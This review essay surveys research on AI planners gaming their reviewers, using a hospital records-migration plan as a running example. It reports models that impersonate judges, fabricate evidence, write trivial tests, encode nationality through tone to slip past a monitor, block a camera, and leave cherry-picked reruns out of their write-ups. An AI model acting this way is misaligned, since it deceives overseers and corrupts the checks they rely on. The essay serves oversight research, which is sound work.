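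They also report that the original authors defend the missing information as part of the design, because people in a hurry don't read everything either. The 24-point rise in false positives now looks like an unreliable measure of what ordinary RLHF does. But the flawed experiment resembles plan review in one important way, because a committee that has never heard of the pharmacy link also scores an argument without the facts that decide whether it is right. When a plan depends on unstated context, training on the committee's scores can improve the argument but can hardly teach the planner to get the link right.

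The finding about program structure may instead reflect a length limit used in training. Programs could be no longer than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Helper functions take up space, so the limit may have favoured dense code whether or not it misled anyone. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model to test this. The comparison model is some evidence against this explanation, because it probably had the same limit and its programs were not nearly as misleading. Counting the helper functions in its programs would be a more direct test.

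### Numbered steps and a hostile critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern with a stronger model and a reviewer that had all the information it needed. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, with access to the problem and the whole solution. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising.

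The model came to rely on mathematical shortcuts and authoritative language, and it sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also inserted comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by the time it was 60 per cent complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept claims without justification. The researchers never trained or altered the judge, so its evaluations became less careful because the solutions changed.

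Kenton and colleagues then tried to make the judge's task easier by requiring numbered steps, each with a character limit, while still rewarding the model only for the judge's approval. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it had without the steps. They suspect that the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics, although they didn't examine the solutions in detail. A character limit may also encourage a model to leave out the justification for a step.

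Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions also failed. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when it submitted one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, but it is relevant to plan review because reviewers often compare competing plans.

Results improved when the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training went on. That stability is valuable in tasks without known answers, where developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

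The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, as debate is meant to encourage, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problems. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the reward favoured objecting. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solutions, though letting the first model reply undid much of the damage. In a parallel study that Kenton and colleagues describe, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A hospital that pays a rival consultant for every plan the committee rejects should expect some of the same behaviour.

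Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If plan reviewers are similar, a planner could learn what wins approval from familiar plans and apply it to new kinds of plans, where it knows much less about what works.

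### Invented evidence

An AI planner can also learn to make up facts to support its case. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used historical London trials from the collection that Cheng and colleagues used. Small Qwen3 models played the prosecutor, and a larger model played a juror who gave a probability of conviction after each of three messages. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that had no basis in it. The reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

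Against a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10 per cent, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The juror's scepticism did not discourage false information, which appeared in 73 per cent of trials after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training with a stubborn one. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, a sceptical reviewer gives planners a reason to write simply, but those planners can't invent evidence. A reviewer who is hard to convince but doesn't check claims may just encourage planners to make more impressive ones.

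The model that played the juror also counted the claims that the evidence didn't support. It could find many of them when given that task, so a reviewer may accept fabrications that it is able to detect. It is less clear that the prosecutor was deliberately lying. Its fabrications became more obvious during training, yet it became worse at recognising them when asked. Teaching the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable persuasion, some honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for misleading tactics. Such a penalty requires something to check the claims against, such as a log of the planner's tests.

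### Rewarding one step at a time

A planner that works in several steps can also use an early step to make a later one look good. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* and define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. A reviewer who judges each step separately may find nothing wrong.

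In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. An AI reviewer scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for example because they all had the same answer. It then wrote a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the starting point was somewhat artificial.)

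MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes which rewards a step can earn. Let rᵢ be the reward at step i of a task with T steps, and let Aᵢ be an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later on. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, training adjusts step i to increase:

ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Ordinary training rewards the model for writing easy tests because they raise the program's score in the next step. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on their own score, so the model gains nothing from making them easy. Both methods used the same scores, and the reviewer never had to notice the cheating. The MONA model's measured score was lower, but its programs did better on the separate tests. A hospital can't train a vendor to ignore its later payments, but it could get a similar effect by hiring one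 firm to write the acceptance tests and another to carry out the migration.

In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English teacher with identical figures as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality, whereas the MONA model's did not.

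The signalling returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a result. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the rewriting step with that decision's score. The tone of the summaries influenced the fixed copy too, so the model again had an incentive to use tone. Waiting for results doesn't prevent this if the measured result rewards the wrong thing. MONA therefore requires approval to depend on whether a step looks useful to the overseer beforehand, which a persuasive planner can influence.

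Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the model has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but they acknowledge that it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by making a person believe that a step will turn out well. They note that this can be more likely if the model explains its step before the overseer scores it. The model can also cheat within one step, for example by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer.

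This limits what MONA can do for plan review. If a committee reads and approves a fifty-step plan all at once, the whole document is a single step for the planner that wrote it. MONA would prevent that planner from writing the plan to make later reviews easier to pass, but it would still reward a misleading paragraph deep in the document. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable harm by itself. They suspect that a series of steps is harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the planner can react to what happens between steps, but they warn that a very long single step is also very hard to judge.

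Small steps make forecasting harder, though. A committee can easily check whether a vendor has copied the laboratory records correctly, but it needs some idea of the rest of the migration to decide whether copying them first is useful. Errors in such forecasts may be tolerable. In a simple simulation, an agent that pushed boxes around a grid could still perform well without cheating when its forecasts were very noisy, as long as training looked a suitable number of steps ahead. If training looked too far ahead, the agent learned to block the camera monitoring it.

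MONA also discourages plans that are new to the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder until they saw how the game turned out. An overseer who had to score the move in advance would probably have marked it down. The same restriction rules out harmful strategies that nobody would understand in time, so how much is lost overall depends on how often incomprehensible plans turn out to be good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for current systems and proposed it for much more capable ones.

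### Training for checkability

Training can also make a model's output easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues began by showing that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not do this. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and asked people to judge its solutions within 45 seconds. As training went on, the model solved each problem in several ways within one answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. People became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

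They then trained for checkability in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns from solutions with known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the *prover*, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
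3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier, which has now seen the latest tricks.

People took no part in this training, yet the helpful solutions became easier for them to judge. By the last round, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only on correctness, a cost that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The sneaky role improved too. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound apart from a subtle flaw, and people caught fewer of them. (This last result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws.)

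This is compatible with the finding by Wen and colleagues that training on correctness was fairly harmless, because the two problems are different. Training only on correctness does not reward clarity, so a model's text can drift into a form that reviewers misjudge. That can increase the scatter of their estimates, but the training does not reward pushing their errors towards approval. Training on approval does, and so it increases exploitability.

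The prover-verifier game also differs from the failed attempt with numbered steps, in which Kenton and colleagues prescribed a format and kept the same judge throughout. Kirchner and colleagues let the prover choose its format, and their verifier kept learning from the right answers. When they rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, without assigning roles, the verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions. This result also came from a flawed pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that the two roles are necessary.

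The verifier's ability also mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have worked, but the result is plausible, since a reviewer as capable as the planner doesn't need a clear explanation. A hospital that used its best AI model to review plans might therefore end up with plans that its staff couldn't follow.

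The greatest obstacle to using this method for plans is that it requires knowing which solutions are correct. The answers to school mathematics problems are available immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a plan for a records migration was good. Developers could use completed projects or a substitute, such as a model that predicts experimental results, but a planner might learn to exploit the substitute's errors. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write clearly where answers are available would also write clearly on other subjects, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

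They also suggest avoiding the legibility tax by having one model find the solution and training a second to explain it clearly. The second model could turn a sound but confusing migration plan into one the committee can follow. It would also determine what the explanation leaves out, so its training would have to penalise omitting the pharmacy link.

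## Research proposals judged before and after they are carried out

The training experiments used tasks with known answers. Research proposals are closer to real plans. Reviewers can score a proposal, a researcher can carry it out, and other reviewers can then score it after seeing the results. The drop from the first score to the second estimates how much the first reviewers overrated the proposal. Machine learning suits such studies because an experiment often takes days or weeks instead of years, and researchers can usually measure the outcome on a standard test.

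### The same ideas scored twice

Two linked Stanford studies used research proposals in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, using the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a single style so that the wording wouldn't reveal the author. When 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, they rated the AI proposals as more novel (an average of 5.64, against 4.84) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

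In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each carried out one of these proposals, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI system. The researchers assigned the proposals at random within each expert's preferred topics. The experts had three months, spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know whether a person or the AI system had written each proposal, then scored the papers and the code.

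| Average score (1–10) | Human proposals, before → after | AI proposals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI proposals' scores fell significantly more than the human proposals' scores on all four measures. On the later reviewers' effectiveness scale, 6 means a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means hardly any improvement. The first reviewers had expected the average AI proposal to score 6, but it scored about 4.

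The AI proposals also ended up below the human ones on every score, but this reversal is much less certain than the drop. When each proposal's reviews are averaged, none of the final differences is statistically significant. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are significant only if every review counts as a separate observation, even though four or five reviewers judged each paper.

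The early scores were also a poor guide to which individual proposals would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the research was carried out was 0.16 for human proposals and −0.09 for AI ones. For excitement scores on AI proposals it was −0.32, so the proposals that seemed most exciting at first tended, if anything, to be rated less exciting afterwards. These figures are imprecise. With only 24 AI proposals, the true correlation for their overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers at either stage would pull the measured correlation towards zero. Still, a funder who had used the first scores to choose among these proposals would probably have gained little.

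### Rival explanations for the drop

Regression to the mean probably explains little of the fall in the AI proposals' novelty score. A proposal that scores unusually high the first time has often had some luck with its reviewers, so it tends to score lower the second time. That would explain the result if the researchers had picked proposals because reviewers liked them, but they assigned them at random. The proposals that experts carried out had also started close to the first study's averages. The AI proposals had scored 5.78 for novelty, against an average of 5.64, and the human ones 4.91, against 4.84. Luck might therefore account for about a tenth of a point, but the novelty score of the AI proposals fell by more than a point.

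The optimizer's curse may have come in earlier, when the AI system chose which of its own ideas to submit. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared these in pairs, and the ideas that won most often went to the reviewers. Si and colleagues chose this ranker because, of those they tried, it was the best at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, with an accuracy of 71.4 per cent. It was therefore good at predicting what reviewers like. If it also overrated some of the same kinds of ideas as reviewers do, choosing a handful out of 200 would have favoured those ideas. The human authors had ten days to write one proposal each and probably considered far fewer alternatives. Stronger selection may therefore explain some of the extra drop, in which case the drop would shrink if researchers carried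 out AI ideas drawn at random from the 200.

The experts might also have damaged the AI proposals by changing them. Si and colleagues allowed changes to experimental details but not to the proposed method, and counted an average of 2.9 changes per human proposal and 3.1 per AI proposal. The most serious change was to six AI proposals that included evaluations by human judges, which the experts replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Without those six proposals, the average drop in the overall score was 2.01 instead of 1.98, so this change doesn't explain the result.

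*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reads the study as having ruled out such changes altogether. That is a little too strong, because the AI proposals also had more changes to their measures of success (13 across 24 proposals, against 5 across 19) and to their datasets (18 against 11). Some of these changes are better seen as part of the overestimate than as an alternative to it. One AI proposal named a dataset that didn't exist. Another promised a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer of the written proposal praised as a possible major contribution. The expert couldn't afford the study, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking it. A planner can promise expensive work without spending anything, and reviewers may give the proposal credit as if the work were already funded.

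Experts also spent less time on the AI proposals, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ones. They may have worked less hard, or the AI proposals may have required less work. The later reviewers thought the experts had followed both kinds of proposal about equally faithfully (6.42 for AI and 6.48 for human) and rated the code equally good, so poor workmanship is an unlikely explanation.

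Finally, the later reviewers may have been stricter. They commented on weak comparisons, missing analyses and computing costs that the earlier reviewers had hardly mentioned. This probably explains why even the human proposals lost 0.63 on their overall score while their other scores stayed level. But a uniformly stricter standard would have lowered the human and AI proposals' scores by the same amount, and the AI proposals lost 1.35 more than the human ones.

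The reviewers' comments suggest that many in the first group went wrong by scoring proposals on the assumption that they would work. One called a good outcome "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out" but still described the paper that would follow if they went well. This rewards a proposal for what it would achieve if it succeeded and ignores how likely that is, which favours ambitious proposals over modest ones. A hospital committee would make the same mistake if it scored a plan for a two-week migration by how convenient that would be, without considering whether the migration was likely to take only two weeks.

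The extra drop of 1.35 doesn't measure exploitability, because no planner wrote one version of a proposal to inform reviewers and another to win their approval. The human authors had a reason to write for approval, since the five best-scoring proposals each earned a $1,000 bonus. Nobody showed that the AI system was trying to persuade anyone. The proposals had also been rewritten in a single style, which removed much of what a persuasive writer could have used, yet the ideas themselves still looked better than they were.

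The AI proposals had seemed more novel and their scores then fell further, but novelty may not be the cause, because the two groups also differed in who wrote them, how heavily their ideas had been selected and how practical their experiments were. A fairer test would compare more and less novel proposals from the same source. The reviewers were people, and AI reviewers may react differently. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers of papers concentrate on technical validity and attend less to novelty than experts do.

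### How well anyone can predict results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to predict which of two ideas would do better on a given set of tests. This question has a definite answer, whereas scores for excitement are partly a matter of taste. The pairs of ideas came from published papers, and each idea was summarised without its results. Twenty-five researchers who knew the topics judged 45 of these pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic would have raised accuracy to 60 per cent, but this overstates the researchers' skill because the best were chosen after their answers had been scored.

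A version of GPT-4.1 that had been trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up older papers was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4 per cent). The experts were right on 22, and the difference is too small to show who is better. The model's 77 per cent accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that results are partly predictable. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent. This may understate its ability, because its answer counted as wrong if it changed when the order of the two ideas was swapped, a rule that didn't apply to the experts.

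When the more mathematical idea in a pair was the worse one, its complexity often misled the study's experts but not the trained model. The model slightly preferred longer descriptions, though it could still recognise long ideas that didn't work. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference. These results are encouraging for a reviewer of ordinary papers, which were not written to fool this model.

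Bansal and colleagues asked five AI models to forecast scores rather than choose between two ideas. Three AI models had first proposed and implemented 269 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs or predicting New York taxi fares, so the true effect of each change on its program's score was known. In half of the cases, the researchers had asked for a change that would make the score worse, to balance the set. The five models then forecast the new score for each change.

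The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra 0.38, while two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored only 0.18 and 0.13. The direction was easier to predict, and Opus 5.5 got it right for 82 per cent of the changes.

These averages could still badly mislead a committee about a particular decision. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 in a competition using tabular data to 0.02 in one about classifying leaves, where its forecasts were nearly useless. A good record on one kind of plan may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both belong to the same field.

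Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated how much the changes would matter. This is compatible with the optimizer's curse, because they measured how forecasts vary with actual results, while a reviewer needs to know how actual results vary with forecasts. When one change was actually 1 point better than another, Opus 5.5's forecasts differed by 0.61 points on average. The slope in the other direction is R² divided by the reported slope, or 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 forecasts that one idea will do 1 point better than another, the real difference averages about 0.8 points. For the other four models, it averages between 0.62 and 0.72 points. A reviewer who picks the idea with the highest forecast and takes that forecast literally will therefore still expect too much.

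In this study, the models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence against the worry that a model used as both planner and reviewer will favour its own ideas, but no training for approval had shaped the ideas.

### Predicting without the code

An idea's description leaves out much of what determines the result, and the code supplies some of the missing detail. Bansal and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts without showing the models the code that implemented each idea. This made the three strongest models' forecasts less accurate but had little effect on the two weaker models. Showing the models a summary of the data and its first twenty rows improved only Opus 5.5's forecasts.

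This is weak evidence that unstated context makes reviewers less accurate. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, and only Opus 5.5's total gain from having the code, the summary and the sample rows together clearly exceeded it. The weaker models' results also suggest that context helps only reviewers who can use it. For example, attaching the pharmacy software's technical manual to a migration plan wouldn't help a committee that couldn't follow the manual.

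In a second check in the same study, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and their results were nearly the same in 58 cases. Large differences arose mostly where the description left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, or where one model's program ran out of time. A plan that is vague at an important point can be carried out in several ways, some better than others, and a reviewer can't know which one the implementer will choose. One of the Stanford proposals was so vague that the expert would have had to invent the method, and the researchers dropped it from the study.

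Wen, Si and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied what their reviewer could read about earlier research. On 600 pairs, an untrained GPT-4.1 was right 42.0 per cent of the time with no papers to consult, 38.8 per cent with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0 per cent with summaries of the whole papers. Its accuracy could fall below 50 per cent because the scoring rule was strict. With only the abstracts, it leaned towards older ideas. In this case, missing information may have made the reviewer unfair to new ideas, though in other cases it can make a reviewer too generous.

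None of these experiments let a planner decide what to leave out. The researchers removed the code from every idea, good or bad, which made the forecasts less accurate without biasing them toward any idea. The experiments are therefore evidence about the errors reviewers ordinarily make, but not about how much a planner could gain by choosing what to omit.

### A predictor that ended up worse than chance

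A predictor that is right more often than not looks like a quick substitute for real experiments, and Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using theirs to train models that propose ideas. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something very similar in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* and tracked the predictor's accuracy during training.

Their planner, or *proposer*, was a Qwen3.8-27B model that suggested changes to the way researchers train small language models. Testing each suggestion takes a full training run, and they estimated that testing 25,600 of them on one of the larger models would cost more than $16 million. So they had another model, GPT-6-sol, predict how much each change would help, and they gave the proposer a higher reward when the predicted improvement was larger. They also gave it a small bonus for suggestions unlike the others in the same batch, to encourage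 exploration. GPT-6-sol did not change during training, but for each prediction it read a file of past experiments and their results. The file held 100 experiments at the start.

The researchers compared two versions of this arrangement. In one, the file stayed fixed. In the other, called LM2LM, they paused training after 16, 40, 64 and 96 steps, tested 31 to 38 of the suggestions that the predictor then rated highest, and added the results to the file. To check the predictor, they ran four suggestions for each of 60 test cases and counted how often it had ranked a pair correctly.

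| | Fixed file | Updated file (LM2LM) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, step 16 | 72% | 61–69% throughout |
| Pairs ranked correctly, step 128 | 37% | 61% |
| Rewarded suggestions that were worse than their group's average, step 128 | 55% | 30–36% at the steps reported |
| Predicted reward minus real reward, step 96 | about 2.0 | 0.85 |

With the fixed file, the predictor was useful as a reviewer at first but harmful by the end, when its accuracy had fallen to 37 per cent. It was systematically favouring the worse suggestion. Unfamiliar suggestions alone should have reduced it to guessing, with an accuracy near 50 per cent. Training had rewarded whatever the predictor overrated, so a high rating had become evidence against a suggestion.

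The proposer did this without any persuasive writing. The predictor saw only a list of the settings the proposer wanted to change, with their old and new values. The proposer won approval entirely through its choice of which plans to propose, and there was no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. Clearer writing and a ban on persuasive language would therefore have made no difference.

Lin and colleagues had also capped the rewards at 6, which protects against rare, enormous errors. But the errors that did the damage were much smaller than the cap. A modest error may do more harm than a very large one that happens once if a planner can repeat it thousands of times.

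#### The same suggestions with a different file

The two versions produced different proposers, so the table mixes the effect of the reviewer's information with the effect of the planner's suggestions. Lin and colleagues separated these effects by having the predictor score the LM2LM proposer's suggestions with both the original file and the updated one. With the original file, the predictor ranked 46 per cent of pairs correctly at step 96 and 44 per cent at step 128, compared with 61 per cent at both steps with the updated file.

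This is an unusually direct test of novelty to the reviewer, because the plans, the planner and the reviewing model were all the same and only the outcomes the reviewer had seen differed. The result supports the view that a plan's novelty depends on the reviewer as much as on the plan. It also means that people can sometimes make a plan less novel without changing it, by showing the reviewer what happened to similar plans.

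For example, one change altered how much text a model called NanoChat reads between adjustments during training. The original file had no record of this change, and the predictor predicted that it would help, with a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25. In real runs the change did harm, scoring about −1.46 on the same scale. With the fixed file, the share of NanoChat suggestions that included the change rose from about 30 to 79 per cent by step 64.

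In the LM2LM version, the first round of tests happened to include seven suggestions with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change −1.66, close to the truth. The proposer was slow to respond, and the change's share of suggestions kept rising to a peak of 45 per cent before falling to 8 per cent by step 64. For another change, to the method for making those adjustments, the predictor correctly predicted from the start that it would help two families of models and hurt NanoChat. The predictor's blind spot was therefore specific to the first change rather than a sign of poor reviewing in general, and the proposer learned to exploit it during training.

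#### Testing the favourites

Testing is most useful on the plans that are about to be chosen, since nobody will approve a plan that the reviewer already dislikes, and so it can't do much harm. When the researchers tested random suggestions instead of the highest-rated ones, with the same number of real runs, the trained proposer's average improvement fell from 17.1 to 10.8 (in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text). The first round of random testing missed the harmful NanoChat change. The second round exposed it after step 40, but the proposer was again slow to respond, and the change's share still peaked at 80 per cent at step 48.

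Random picking also turned up a misleading success. One suggestion replaced part of another model's attention mechanism, which determines how the model relates words to one another, and happened to improve the one case in which the researchers tried it. The predictor's rating of this change went from negative to strongly positive. By step 96, the change made up 53 per cent of the suggestions for that family of models, although on average it made them worse. One good outcome makes a plan less novel, but it can also give reviewers too much confidence. A committee could easily make the same mistake with a vendor whose only previous migration went well.

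Testing only the favourites corrects the reviewer's overestimates but not its underestimates, because nobody tries a good plan that the reviewer has marked down. The approach may therefore leave in place a bias against some new plans, much as MONA would have marked down AlphaGo's Move 37. Rewarding real results doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that ran its own ideas as experiments and learned from the outcomes. With reinforcement learning, it settled on safe, simple ideas, which raised the average quality but not the quality of the best ideas.

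Training against a predictor was still worthwhile as long as real results kept correcting the predictor. The LM2LM proposer's improvements averaged 17.1, compared with 6.2 for GPT-6-sol with 300 past experiments to consult, even though the proposer was a smaller model and its training had needed only 200 real runs. In a separate test, it also did well on a family of models absent from both its training and the predictor's file. This suggests that it had learned some real skill at improving models, as well as how to score well with the predictor.

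The method depends on being able to test plans with few resources. A hospital can't carry out thirty migrations before choosing one, but it may be able to test the part that makes its favourite plan look better than the others, such as a new tool for converting doctors' notes, on a few hundred old records. LM2LM's reasoning suggests that when testing resources are limited, it is better to use them on that part than to spread them evenly over all the plans.

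### When the results are also written to impress

In LM2LM, the results that corrected the predictor came from an automatic measurement that the proposer did not control. In many other settings, the planner reports on its own work. The research group Epoch AI examined such reports in a test of whether AI can do machine-learning research from start to finish, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would match a recent human invention they had never seen.

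GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much its method slowed down training, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Their write-ups made the results look better than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. As with picking the best-looking of ten plans, reporting only the best of ten runs makes a useless method appear to gain about 1.5 times the usual random variation between runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

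The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had based them on. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked each sentence might have found nothing to object to. The models' working notes showed that both knew the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

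Reports like these could undo the benefit of learning from results. If a proposer had written its own entries for the predictor's file, it might have recorded the harmful NanoChat change as a success, and each update would have made the predictor more confident in that change. A committee that judges vendors by their past migrations faces the same risk when the vendors write the case studies, so it would do better to ask the hospitals how the migrations went.

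## Experiments with people and AI judges reviewing plans

Unlike the training experiments, which trained a planner against a fixed reviewer, these experiments kept the planner the same and observed the reviewer, who was a person or an AI judge. Nobody had trained these planners to win approval, so the results are mostly evidence of reviewers' ordinary errors and provide little evidence of how exploitable reviewers are. But the researchers controlled how each plan or argument was presented to the reviewer, and several varied its length, its detail or the work needed to check it.

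### Six everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people supervising an AI assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. The assistant had six tasks in a simulated environment, such as setting an alarm and paying off a credit card. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan of steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers divided people into four groups. One could edit the plans, one could approve or correct each action during execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

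The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. Three of the original plans were sound (rated 5) and three were flawed. Trust counted as matching quality if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. The match rate was between 0.03 and 0.27 on the three tasks with flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and between 0.75 and 0.97 on the tasks with sound plans.

The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones 87 per cent of the time and the sound ones just as often. Their trust in the sound plans therefore doesn't show that they could recognise a sound plan.

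| Task | Rating of original plan | Trusted it, among people who couldn't edit | Average rating after editing (two groups) | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 84% | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 84% | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 94% | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 95% | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 86% | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% |
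| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% |

The match rate penalises some reasonable judgments. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable, since it usually worked despite its flaw. The currency plan is the clearest failure of review, because it never worked and 84 per cent of people trusted it. It put both trades into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed one. People had learned this rule in a tutorial, but they had to remember it while reading a plan that looked complete. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan.

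Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan, and the assistant then got the trades right 10 to 13 per cent of the time. But they made the sound plans worse. When people edited the plans and then let the assistant run alone, it succeeded at the alarm task 75 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent without any human involvement. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical. Editing made people less confident and was more tiring, but it didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

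Supervising the execution helped more on the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from 6 to 23 per cent among people who couldn't edit the plan. They could see which itinerary the assistant had picked, but most still let the mistake through.

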